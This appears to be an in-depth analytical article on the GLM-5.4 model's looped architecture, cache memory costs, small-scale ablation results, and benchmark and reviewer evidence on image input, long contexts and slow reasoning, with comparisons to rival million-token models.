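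If GLM-5.4 also keeps IndexShare, the loop raises the computation for one new token at the end of a full window from about 135 billion to 153 billion multiplications, or 14%. With fresh selections in the second pass, the increase would be 36%. On a short input, the loop adds about 36% either way, because most of the computation is in the layers themselves rather than the indexers. With IndexShare, the loop therefore adds proportionally least on the longest inputs. Z.ai reports speeds of up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at busy ones.

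The second pass also reuses stored keys and values. When a token goes through layer 27 for the second time, the layer compares it with the entries that layer 27 stored for the selected tokens on the first pass. The second pass stores new, refined entries only for a sliding window of the last 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, and uses first-pass entries for anything older. Layers 55 to 78 run after the loop and build their cache from hidden states that have been through both passes.

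A 128-token window would be far too small if the second pass could attend to nothing else. The GLM-5 report describes a similar test Zhipu ran on an older 9-billion-parameter model, in which every other layer could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Without retraining, the model's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.28 to 6.51 on RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining items scattered through long text. Further training raised it only to 44.93. The reused selection gives GLM-5.4's second pass access to the distant text that those layers lacked.

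### Memory for a full window

The cache formula shows how much memory this design saves. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from the GLM-5 base model, so GLM-5.4 very probably stores the same 576 numbers per token in each layer. The text of the GLM-5 report says there are 80 layers, but its table of dimensions lists 3 of one type and 75 of another, for a total of 78. The configuration file and the loop diagram also have 78, so that number is almost certainly right.

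Without a loop, a full window then takes 1,048,576 × 78 × 576 × 2 bytes, or 94.2 gigabytes. Many hosts store the cache with one byte per number, which halves the total.

| Design | Cache entries per token | Two bytes per number | One byte per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 78 | 94.2 GB | 47.1 GB |
| Loop with a second cache for layers 27 to 54 | 106 | 128.0 GB | 64.0 GB |
| GLM-5.4 | 78, plus 28 for the latest 128 tokens | 94.2 GB | 47.1 GB |
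| Loop over all 78 layers with a second cache | 156 | 188.4 GB | 94.2 GB |

A second cache for the 28 looped layers would enlarge the cache by 28/78, or 36%, adding 33.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. GLM-5.4's extra window takes 128 × 28 × 576 × 2 bytes, or about 4.1 megabytes. This is 1/8,192 as much memory, and it doesn't grow with the input.

A naive loop, with a separate cache for every pass, would double the cache memory for the looped layers. Maier writes that it "doubles the memory cost", but this overstates the increase for GLM-5.4 as a whole, because 50 of the 78 layers run only once and would not need a second cache. The total would double only if the loop covered the entire model, as in the last row of the table.

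The indexers also need memory, because each one stores a key for every token. In DeepSeek's design, all the heads of an indexer share one key of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, 78 indexers, one for each layer, would need a total of 10.5 gigabytes for a full window. IndexShare reduces the number of indexers to about 20, which need 2.7 gigabytes in total.

Even without a second cache, a full window is a tight fit in memory. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could not previously run at its full million tokens on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 93 of each GPU's 141 gigabytes. vLLM's test setup used at most 92% of the memory, which leaves about 37 gigabytes per GPU for everything else. When the GPUs split the model's layers between them in the usual way,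 each one needs its own copy of the compressed cache, which takes 47 gigabytes and therefore does not fit. A loop with a second cache would have needed 64 gigabytes per GPU.

vLLM's solution relies on sparse attention. Since a layer consults only 2,048 tokens at a time, the server can move most of the cache to its ordinary memory and fetch the selected entries as needed. By default it keeps room on the GPU for twice that number per request. The indexer's keys have to stay on the GPU, because the indexer scores all of them for each new token. With this method GLM-5.3 can run at its full length on the eight GPUs. The published speed measurements are for much shorter inputs, however. The test conversations grew to about 86,000 tokens, so they show that a server can handle more sessions at once and reveal little about its speed at a million tokens.

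The same method should work for GLM-5.4 because its second pass needs mostly the same entries as the first. A host that can serve GLM-5.3 at its full context length should need little extra memory for GLM-5.4's loop, although the vision encoder adds some.

### Cheap to read, but not always read well

The savings apply to any text because they come from the model's structure. A layer attends to at most 2,048 selected tokens, whether the input is a novel or a codebase, and the second pass stores at most 128 tokens of its own. Accuracy is not guaranteed, because it depends on whether the indexer has learned to give high scores to the tokens that matter.

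The GLM-5 report calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", since the cache keeps every token and the indexer can select any of them. This is a fair description of what the model stores, but each layer attends only to the 2,048 tokens ranked highest by the indexer. A relevant token ranked 2,049th has no direct effect on that layer's output, just as if it had been deleted. In the report, the HotpotQA score is three points lower with sparse attention, a small sign that the method can lose information.

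Longer inputs make the selection harder. At 128,000 tokens the indexer keeps about 1.6% of the text, and at one million it keeps 0.2%. A longer input also contains more passages that look relevant but are not. Tan and colleagues note that a larger set of candidates can interfere with retrieval and weaken recall over long distances.

The model can recover when one layer fails to select a relevant passage. With about 20 indexers, a new token can attend to up to 40,960 positions across the layers, or 4% of a full window, though the real number is much lower because the selections overlap. The selected tokens also carry information from text they attended to earlier. The model selects again for every token it writes, so a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to find a passage it missed. The loop adds few such chances, because the second pass is limited to the first pass's selection and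 the latest 128 tokens.

A poor selection of tokens hurts some tasks more than others. Looking up one function in a large codebase may require only a few dozen tokens, while listing every place where the code calls that function could require thousands, spread over the whole input. When Bai and colleagues kept every fourth indexer in GLM-5 without retraining or a search, its RULER score fell only from 97.7 to 96.2. On GraphWalks, where a model has to follow links through a large network described in the prompt, the score fell from 92.7 to 74.9. This pattern was deliberately crude, and one found by search brought the GraphWalks score back up to 90.3. But the crude pattern's results show that a model can find planted facts almost perfectly and still do badly when it has to connect many parts of a long input.

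The GLM-5 report compares sparse attention with full attention only up to 128,000 tokens, an eighth of GLM-5.4's window. Z.ai got good results at that length, so the indexer probably also works reasonably well on somewhat longer inputs, but the results are weak evidence of how well it works at a million tokens.

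## What controlled experiments and benchmarks measure

Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without a benchmark table. The launch post has one controlled experiment, which ran five text tests on a much smaller model. Only one of the tests involves long documents, and they are about a tenth as long as the million-token window. The developer documentation has a chart comparing GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3.

### The 30-billion-parameter experiment

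Z.ai compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the GLM-5 base model. One version runs some of its layers twice and the other runs every layer once. Researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation, because it compares models that differ in one feature. The two versions have the same number of parameters, but the looped one took about 10% more computation to train in total. Both answered in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Maier gives all five pairs of scores:

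| Test | Content | Without loop | With loop | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 | 13.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 | 16.6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 | 12.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, multiple choice | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 | 12.0% |
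| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 | 6.6% |

Mathematics seems to benefit most, but the ordinary version also had the most room to improve there. To allow for this, the last column divides each gain by the points the ordinary version had missed. On that measure, four of the tests show similar gains, and AA-LCR is in the middle. The loop seems to have made the small model better in general, and there is no sign that it helped especially with long documents.

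Chance could account for part of the 7.3-point gain on AA-LCR. The test has 100 questions, and the two scores correspond to 121 and 143 correct answers out of 300, so Z.ai probably ran each question three times. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference (roughly how far chance alone would typically move it) is about 4 points if the repeated runs count as independent and up to 7 if they don't, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, which would give a standard error of about 0.6 points if Z.ai used them all. Chance is therefore much less likely to explain the smaller gain of 3.4 points on that test.

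Since all five scores rose, the whole improvement is very unlikely to be noise. But these calculations account only for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Two training runs of the same design can also produce somewhat different scores, and Z.ai has published only one pair.

### What AA-LCR tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, built AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) from real documents such as company reports, legal texts, academic papers and government consultations. Each question comes with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, so the test requires a context window of about 128,000 tokens.

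To answer a question in AA-LCR, the model has to find several facts, often in different documents, and work out the answer from them. This is therefore harder than tests that require the model to repeat a sentence hidden in a long text, and closer to what an agent does when it traces a fault through several files. A second language model compares the result with a reference answer, using a prompt that Artificial Analysis publishes in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods.

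Still, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, is less than a tenth of GLM-5.4's window, and the indexer's selection gets harder as the input grows. The gain from 40.33 to 47.67 at that length therefore doesn't show how accuracy changes between 100,000 and a million tokens.

### The extra computation

The 10% difference in training computation makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it is too small to explain the gains by itself. Ten percent more computation is about a seventh of a doubling. If computation alone had produced the gains, a full doubling at the same rate would add 53 points on AA-LCR and 25 on MMLU-Pro, far more than a doubling adds in ordinary training.

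How Z.ai used the extra computation matters more. If the small model loops the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4 does, the loop adds about 36% to the computation for each training token. Both versions may have been trained on the same text, with the loop active for roughly the last 28% of training, since 0.36 × 0.28 is about 0.10. The comparison would then be fair with respect to training text. Alternatively, Z.ai may have finished the ordinary model first and then trained the looped one on about 7% more text. Developers often save their best mathematics, science and long-document material for the end of training, so even a little additional text could raise these scores if the loop had no effect.

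A comparison with an ordinary model given the same additional training would settle the question. Maier mentions no such model and notes that the experiment is not matched for computation.

The looped version also produced between 2% and about 15% fewer output tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai interprets this as a sign that some of the reasoning has moved from the written text into the second pass through the layers. Maier finds this plausible but points out that the additional training could also have shortened the output.

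The looped model uses more computation per answer than the ordinary model, despite its shorter answers. It needs 36% more computation per token, so an answer with 15% fewer tokens still takes about 16% more computation, and one with 2% fewer takes 33% more. On AA-LCR, shorter answers matter even less because most of the computation goes into reading the 100,000 tokens of documents. A fairer test would give the ordinary model a longer chain of thought, so that both models use the same amount of computation. That might narrow the gap, since longer reasoning often improves results.

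It is also doubtful whether GLM-5.4 itself writes shorter answers. Z.ai acknowledges that it tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction, which the company says improve accuracy. The flagship's later training differed from the small model's, and the effect of that difference could easily outweigh a reduction of a few percent.

### From 30 billion to 750 billion parameters

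GLM-5.4 is 25 times the size of the model in the experiment. Their shared architecture is a reason to expect some benefit at the larger size, and Z.ai says it validated the loop at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters. But it published numbers only for 30 billion, so readers can't tell whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get larger.

The flagships have less room to improve. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) scored GLM-5.2 at 71% on AA-LCR and 89% on GPQA Diamond. That left GLM-5.2 only 11 points to gain on GPQA Diamond, where the small model gained 8.7. As a crude extrapolation, if the loop removed the same share of GLM-5.2's errors as it did of the small model's, AA-LCR would rise to about 75% and GPQA Diamond to about 91%. With 100 questions, a 4-point difference on AA-LCR would be hard to distinguish from chance.

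The benefit of a second pass may also depend on depth. Smaller models usually have fewer layers than GLM-5.4's 78, so a second pass may help them with problems that a deeper model can already solve in one. A large model could instead gain more, because it may have more stored knowledge to combine in the second pass. The loop probably helps GLM-5.4 somewhat, but nobody outside Z.ai can say how much.

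Now that hosts have the weights, outsiders could partly measure what the second pass contributes by running GLM-5.4 without it. The result would need careful interpretation because the later layers have learned to use the second pass's output, so removing it would make the model look worse than one trained without a second pass.

### The claim of parity with much larger models

Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, about three to four times its size. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, a Beijing News report (罗, 2026), attributes the claim to Zhipu's official account on 23 November. IT之家 repeated it when the API opened on 2 December, and China Science Daily stated it as fact two days later. Neither of the later articles gives a supporting score in its text.

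Two days after the launch, the headline of a Korean report, *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026), described as a claim the idea that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs on par with models of 2 to 3 trillion. It added that the only figures were for the 30-billion-parameter model.

Those figures could not support the claim even if they held exactly for the larger model, because Z.ai compared the looped model with an ordinary one of equal size. To support a claim about models three or four times as large, Z.ai would have needed to compare the looped 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary ones of roughly 80 to 120 billion parameters.

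The claim is also unclear, because models of the same size differ so much in performance. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 both have 744 billion parameters, yet GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. GLM-5.3-Flash, with less than half as many parameters, later scored 57 on a slightly revised index, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. A strong 750-billion-parameter model can therefore beat a weak 2-trillion-parameter model on some tests. Checking the claim would require the names of the larger models and the tests.

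GLM-5.4 is less likely to match a much larger model on tasks that depend on stored facts, because a model with more parameters can generally store more facts and the loop adds no parameters. It might match the larger model at planning a program but store less information about an obscure software library. Image input and the length of the context window have no direct connection with the claim of parity, though articles often list all three together.

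### The win-rate chart against GLM-5.3

The only known result for the flagship, GLM-5.4, is from a chart in Z.ai's developer documentation, which Maier describes. GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of its comparisons with GLM-5.3, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Its win rate is 69% if ties are excluded and 64% if each tie counts as half a win.

Z.ai does not report the tasks, the number of comparisons or the method of judging. The missing number is probably the least serious omission, because wins lead losses by 28 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 5 points with 1,000 independent comparisons and about 23 with only 50, so even with 50 the lead would be unlikely to be luck.

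The choice of tasks could change the result much more. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.4 for making games, 3D scenes and mechanical parts with code, and testing on such tasks would favour a model trained for them. Ordinary repairs to existing software might show a smaller lead, or none. The method of judging can also affect the result. People tend to agree on whether a program passes its tests but differ on which of two web pages looks better, and language models used as judges often rate longer or more elaborate answers higher.

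The chart probably doesn't measure image understanding, because GLM-5.3 accepts only text. It would either fail every task with a picture or need a separate tool to describe the picture, so a sensible comparison would leave such tasks out. The chart also doesn't show how long the inputs were.

The chart can't isolate the effect of the loop either, because GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 share the GLM-5 base model but GLM-5.4 also has vision and further training. The chart is modest evidence that GLM-5.4 is better than its predecessor on whatever Z.ai tested, and it suggests that adding vision did not badly damage performance on text.

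### Image understanding

GLM-5.4 has no known score on any test of image understanding. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed*, updated the day after the API opened, lists native vision but no benchmark results. It links to the Hugging Face page for the weights, where Z.ai could have published scores. The claims that the model can turn a screenshot into a working web page, read an architecture diagram or find faults in its own 3D renderings are therefore based on demonstrations and what the hosts recommend.

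All five tests in the ablation consist of text, so they don't measure performance on images. The second pass might help the model work out how the parts of a diagram relate, but it can't recover small print that the vision encoder lost. No published experiment separates these effects.

GLM-5.3-Flash is the most closely related model that accepts images, but its best-known scores mostly measure other abilities. *Add evaluation results*, a proposed addition to the model's Hugging Face page, copies three scores from a graph on Z.ai's model card: 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 63.4 on DeepSWE and 55.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The first two test command-line work and programming. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, and about one in seven includes a picture. Developers often leave out the picture questions, and a single total doesn't show how a model did on them.

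Independent results for Flash also show little or nothing about vision. The score of 57 comes from Artificial Analysis's page on GLM-5.3-Flash and is based on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work. The page lists text as the model's only input, which contradicts the model card. It also lists the model as proprietary, although anyone can download its weights, so the entry probably dates from the first days after release.

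Artificial Analysis runs MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures. A good score would show that GLM-5.4 can interpret such images, but programmers would also want to know whether it can read small text in a full-size screenshot and locate a button precisely.

### Long inputs

GLM-5.4 has no known score for retrieval or reasoning at 128,000, 500,000 or one million tokens. The best independent result for a closely related model is GLM-5.2's 71% on AA-LCR, up 9 points from GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2's larger window can't explain this gain, because the benchmark's documents also fit in GLM-5.1's window of 200,000 tokens.

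Better reasoning is a more likely cause. GLM-5.2 improved by 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 16 on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and neither test requires reading long documents. It also averaged 43,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. The additional reasoning may have helped it combine facts that GLM-5.1 had also found.

GLM-5.3 has only an overall score. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 on an index of nine tests that includes AA-LCR, but the AA-LCR result can't be worked out from the total. The same is true of Flash's 57, which is even weaker evidence about a full window because Flash's page lists a window of 400,000 tokens, less than half the million in vLLM's guide.

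Artificial Analysis (2026) removed AA-LCR, its long-context reasoning test, from its index on 27 October, four weeks before GLM-5.4 appeared, and its methods page now lists the test as a legacy evaluation. Future index scores will therefore be weaker evidence of how well a model handles long documents, and GLM-5.4 could score high on the current index without taking AA-LCR. The company still runs a separate test of long-context reasoning with medical material. Either test would give a first independent score for GLM-5.4 if someone ran it.

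According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai began training GLM-5.2 with IndexShare, in which four layers share one selection of tokens, on sequences of 128,000 tokens. It may well have used longer ones later. GLM-5.3's programming tests allowed up to a million tokens, but like GLM-5.2's, they score only the finished job.

Testing a full window properly would not be very difficult. A tester could place each AA-LCR question's documents at different points among 900,000 tokens of unrelated reports and compare the scores with those on the original test. Since the questions and the facts needed to answer them would be the same, a large drop would mean the model loses information in long inputs. Running 100 questions three times each would cost about $420 for input at Z.ai's price, compared with the $1,238.50 Artificial Analysis spent to run GLM-5.3 through its index.

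## What reviewers found with images, video and long tasks

Because GLM-5.4 has no benchmark score for images, the best evidence of how it handles them comes from people who tried it on their own tasks. Most published between 23 November and 1 December, when only Coding Plan subscribers could use the model. Two reviews gave the model pictures or video to work from. The others described a drawing, game or 3D scene in words and judged what the model's code produced, which reveals little about whether it can interpret images.

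### Rebuilding a web page from a video

The most direct test of video input is in *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a review published on 27 November by the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体). The reviewer compared GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on four tasks. GLM-5.3 can't take images, so the reviewer used GLM-5.3-Flash instead for the task that needed them.

For that task, the reviewer recorded the home page of x.ai, the company behind the Grok chatbot, while scrolling from top to bottom, and asked the models to rebuild it. GLM-5.4 produced a page with all the elements, but took so long that the reviewer had a meal and slept in the meantime. The reviewer also accused the model of building from scratch something that already exists.

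To rebuild a page from a recording, a model has to recognise the sections, keep them in order and read the text. A complete page is therefore a good sign that GLM-5.4 got usable information from the video. But x.ai is a public site, so an agent with web access could have opened it, and the model may have learned some of its text in training. A recording of an unpublished page would have ruled out both possibilities.

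It is also unclear how much the result depends on video. An agent can cut a recording into stills and send only those, and the finished page might look the same. Scrolling is an easy kind of video because a few stills can cover the whole page and timing matters only for the animations. The test is better evidence that GLM-5.4 can use screenshots than that it can follow movement.

### A 3D hall from photographs

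The other test with pictures, *实测GLM-5.4* (2026), comes from the technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone). Its testers gave GLM-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra a photograph of the Shenzhen Civic Center and a picture about the themes of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum. Each model had to write code for a 3D version of the building with an exhibition area, a day and night view and an automatic tour. GLM-5.4 worked in Z.ai's programming agent, ZCode, and GPT-6.2 Astra worked in OpenAI's agent, Codex.

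GLM-5.4 made a building with a long wavy roof, a red block on the left, a yellow one on the right and a glass base. It also added towers behind the building and a square with trees in front. GPT-6.2 Astra made a beige architectural model, also with red and yellow blocks, and put an index of the exhibits beside it. The testers preferred GLM-5.4's scene, though they found GPT-6.2 Astra's tidier and its index clear.

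Both models probably used the photograph, but the Civic Center is a landmark that a model could have learned about from text. GLM-5.4 also looked up details online before drawing a plan with dimensions. The testers could have repeated the task without the photograph to check what it contributed.

They then asked each model to double the area of the "digital innovation" zone, leave the rest of the layout alone and update all the files. This is a stricter test than the original task because anyone can measure whether the result is right. However, the account of the hall mostly describes its appearance and doesn't give the areas before and after the change.

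### Looking at its own work

快科技's *实测智谱新模型GLM 5.4 什么叫雷霆大思考啊？* (2026), another Chinese review, calls it a big improvement that GLM-5.4 can take a screenshot when something goes wrong and correct its code.

The same reviewer asked for a one- to two-minute video about a well-known drawing test for language models. GLM-5.4 used code to produce the script, narration, editing and music in one attempt. A shot of a ranking had a small fault, which the model mentioned in its answer but did not fix. It may have found the fault in a screenshot or worked it out from the code.

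钛媒体 offers a rough comparison between GLM-5.4, which can see its results, and GLM-5.3, which can't. The first two tasks were to create a 3D gym and the Hanging Gardens of Babylon from written prompts. GLM-5.3's gym flickered, and the model neither detected nor fixed the problem. In its gardens, the waterfalls flowed upwards. The reviewer found no such faults in GLM-5.4's versions.

You would expect that if GLM-5.4 had inspected its own pictures, but the loop and the further training could also explain it. A single screenshot also wouldn't show a flicker or the direction of a waterfall, so the model would need to compare several frames.

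According to 快科技, the team in charge of Zhipu's new building made a system that checks pictures from the site's cameras every half hour and sends someone to investigate possible hazards. An employee who had never written code built it with Zhipu's model. The review doesn't specify which model examines the pictures and gives no figures for missed hazards or false alarms. The example is therefore weak evidence of image understanding, though it does show what a non-programmer could build.

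### Drawings made by code

Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format that describes an image through shapes and coordinates. GLM-5.4 received only the written request, so its vision encoder wasn't involved. The test measures whether a model can plan where things go and write the code for them.

He tried GLM-5.4 at its low, high and max effort settings. At max, the pelican was recognisable, but the bicycle had an odd post at the front and didn't look as if it could steer. GLM-5.3's drawings were of similar quality. Image input and the loop therefore made no obvious difference to this task, although a comparison of three drawings per model could easily miss a small one.

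The animated scroll in 星海情报局's *AI用上“聚能环”，一节更比六节强？* (2026) is a far more elaborate drawing of the same kind. The reviewer asked for a moving picture with at least six pedestrians and two boats, in the style of *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*, a famous Chinese scroll painting. GLM-5.4 drew many more of both. People walked along the slope of the bridge, and a boat passing under it disappeared behind the deck and came out on the other side. At night, lamps lit the gate and the water.

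Making the boat pass behind the bridge requires some grasp of space, but a program can do it by drawing the bridge after the boat. The reviewer noticed that some boats had the same shape. A second task, a working model of a V8 engine that users could take apart, was never finished.

Good visual design doesn't require image input. In June, Willison noted that GLM-5.2, which accepts only text, ranked second on Code Arena's web development leaderboard, behind Claude Fable 5. He had assumed that a model needed image input to be that good at building web pages.

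Z.ai's own demonstrations are mostly similar to these tests. In one showcase video, code written by GLM-5.4 builds a six-jointed robot arm in the design program FreeCAD. The video shows that the code runs and produces a plausible shape, but not whether the joints would carry a load or whether the model looked at the arm while designing it.

### Marathon thinking

Almost every reviewer complained that GLM-5.4 is slow because of the "marathon thinking" that Z.ai acknowledges. Chinese reviewers prefer a phrase that roughly means "thunderous big thinking". Models have to learn in training when to stop reasoning, and GLM-5.4 often reasons for too long.

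Long reasoning sometimes helped GLM-5.4. 快科技's reviewer asked for a rocket in the building game *Besiege* but didn't allow the model to test it in the game. GLM-5.4 worked through the launch in its reasoning, including which button to press at which second. The task took nearly two hours, and the rocket flew at the first attempt. But when the same reviewer wanted the icon extracted from a file, the model spent seven minutes reasoning without finding a way. In the gym task, it spent more than ten minutes reasoning before it began, and 钛媒体's reviewer felt that this had mainly produced trees and roads outside the gym.

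Besides the 3D hall, 雷峰网's testers asked for a browser game about running an export business and a 60-second explanatory film. The table compares GLM-5.4's times on these and other tasks with those of rival models.

| Task | Time with GLM-5.4 | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging Gardens (钛媒体) | Over 2 hours | GPT-6.2 Sol, under 20 minutes | Over 6 |
| Trading game (雷峰网) | 385 minutes | GPT-6.2 Astra, 20.7 minutes | 18.6 |
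| 3D hall and short film (雷峰网) | Over 6 hours each | GPT-6.2 Astra, at most about 26 minutes each | Over 13 |
| Extracting an icon (快科技) | 7 minutes, unfinished | Other models, under 2 minutes by the reviewer's estimate | Over 3.5 |

The trading game has the most detailed record. GLM-5.4 made 183 requests and wrote about 516,000 tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra made 39 requests and wrote 26,000. Dividing tokens by time, including the time spent running tools, gives about 22 tokens per second for GLM-5.4 and 21 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GLM-5.4 therefore took longer because it wrote about 20 times as much.

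Across all three of 雷峰网's tasks, GLM-5.4 wrote about 1.48 million tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra about 76,000, again a ratio of nearly 20.

The loop can't explain differences this large, though several reviewers blame it for the delays. It adds 14% to 36% to the computation for each token, by the earlier count, and the looped model wrote shorter answers in Z.ai's small experiment. Zhipu's models also produced long reasoning before the loop was introduced. In *疑似思考链路太长*, a post on GLM-5.3-Flash's Hugging Face page, a user reports that Flash easily falls into long thinking and can't stop, and suspects that a compressed indexer is the cause.

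A likelier cause is how Zhipu trains its models to reason, made worse by the effort setting. Aleinikov writes that GLM-5.4 runs at maximum effort by default in Claude Code and Codex, where it is thorough with subtle bugs but can time out on trivial requests. He recommends a lower setting for simple work, which is sensible, although he didn't run benchmarks himself.

Long reasoning also uses up the output limit. At 75 tokens per second, the middle of Z.ai's range for busy periods, ten minutes of thinking produces 45,000 tokens. If reasoning counts towards the limit of 128,000 tokens per answer, as it usually does, the model would reach the limit after 28 minutes of thinking. The answer could then be cut off before the model had written any of the code.

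At Z.ai's API price, the 516,000 output tokens for the trading game would cost $2.27, not counting input. Subscribers instead draw on a weekly allowance, which Z.ai raised by 50% at launch. They can do as much work each week as before only if GLM-5.4 uses no more than 1.5 times as many tokens as its predecessor for the same work.

### How far single runs can be trusted

One successful run shows that a model can do a task, but not how often. If GLM-5.4 could rebuild a web page in only 1 of 20 attempts, a reviewer who tried once would still have a 5% chance of seeing it succeed. A single success therefore rules out only very low success rates. Six successes in six similar tasks would be much more informative, since a model that succeeded less than about 60% of the time would be unlikely to complete all six.

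Another problem with company demonstrations is that the company chooses which attempts to show. If a design works once in ten attempts, a company that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one good video. Z.ai may well have needed only one attempt for the robot arm, but viewers can't tell from the video.

Judgements of appearance are also personal, and the reviewers knew which model had produced each result. 雷峰网's testers preferred all three of GLM-5.4's results to those of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the gym task, 钛媒体's reviewer thought GPT-6.2 Sol's result had a sense of style that GLM-5.4's lacked. The two outlets tested different OpenAI models on different tasks, so both judgements could be right.

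The slowness is much better established, because several people found it independently and Z.ai admits it. It is less certain how slow the model is. 钛媒体's reviewer suspected that Z.ai was limiting the new model's speed, and 雷峰网 had already left out waiting time caused by interruptions.

### How close anyone came to a million tokens

None of these reviewers asked GLM-5.4 about several hundred thousand tokens of documents or code. Their prompts ranged from a sentence to a few pages of instructions, with some pictures. The x.ai recording may have been the largest input. If it lasted 30 seconds and the software sent two full-size frames per second, it would have used about 161,000 tokens at the rate estimated earlier for screenshots. The real figure was probably much lower, since models usually shrink video frames.

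雷峰网's figure of 1.48 million output tokens is a running total over many requests, so it doesn't show how long any single input was, even though it is larger than the context window. The article's introduction gives the figure for each task, but the detailed account gives it for all three together, which is consistent with the 516,000 tokens for the game.

If ZCode kept all of the model's reasoning in the conversation, the trading game would still have put at least 516,000 tokens in the million-token window, plus files and tool results. But many agents delete old reasoning to save space, which would have kept the session far smaller.

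Even if the session had filled the context window, that would not have shown that the model could use what was in it. After GLM-5.4 finished the game, the testers asked it to close the Vancouver route in rounds 6 and 7 without losing goods in transit or breaking old saved games. GLM-5.4 had to understand code it had written hours before, but it could reopen the files and read the relevant parts. To test its memory of a long input, a reviewer would have to ask about something that appeared only once, early in the session, and prevent the agent from looking it up.

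## How GLM-5.4 compares with other million-token models of 2026

A million-token window was already common among leading models when GLM-5.4 appeared. On 23 November, eighteen of the twenty highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had a window of one million tokens, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max had 984,000, and one other model had 500,000. The leading closed models generally accept images too. The combination of image input and a million-token window is rarer among models with downloadable weights, but GLM-5.4 was not the first of these to offer it.

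### Scores and costs of the main rivals

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is the best common measure for these models. The current version, introduced on 27 October, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company also records each model's cost and time per task. The table gives the leaderboard's figures from 23 November, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

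| Model | Context window (tokens) | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 65 | $26.54 | 41.5 | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 million | 62 | $4.00 | 14.1 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1 million | 50 | | | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 million | 46 | $3.68 | 37.0 | Promised by 4 November |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 million | 32 | $5.01 | 29.8 | Open |
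| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 million | 28 | $0.58 | 35.9 | Open |
| GLM-5.4 | 1 million | | | | Open |

Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Meta makes Muse Wonder, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a news report on the new index, gives the date for Kimi's weights. GLM-5.4 has no known score, so its closest stand-in is GLM-5.3, which has the same base model.

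Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* on 13 November, just behind Claude Fable 5.2, which probably means it scored 60 or 61. Every model that high on the leaderboard has a million-token window. Mistral recommends Mistral Large 4 alongside GLM-5.4 for coding and agents, but the table omits Mistral Large 4 because Mistral's announcement doesn't give its context window.

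GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the previous Artificial Analysis index and 32 on the new one because the tests changed, not because the model got worse. Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, and 60% of the index now depends on questions or answers that aren't public, so developers can't train on them, even by accident. The change lowered the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best models with published weights, were 26 points behind the leader on the new index.

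Zhipu's position has changed a lot since June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GLM-5.2 ranked third among all available models on the index at the time, with 51 points against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. In November GLM-5.3 was 33 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The harder tests account for part of that difference, and the closed models have also improved.

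GLM-5.4 would need to score 14 points higher than GLM-5.3 to match Kimi K3.1 Pro and 33 points higher to match Claude Fable 5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, on an older and easier index. The same gain would bring GLM-5.4 to 43, level with Qwen4 Max. GLM-5.4 probably scores above GLM-5.3, given Z.ai's own win-rate chart, but it is very unlikely to match the best closed models on this index.

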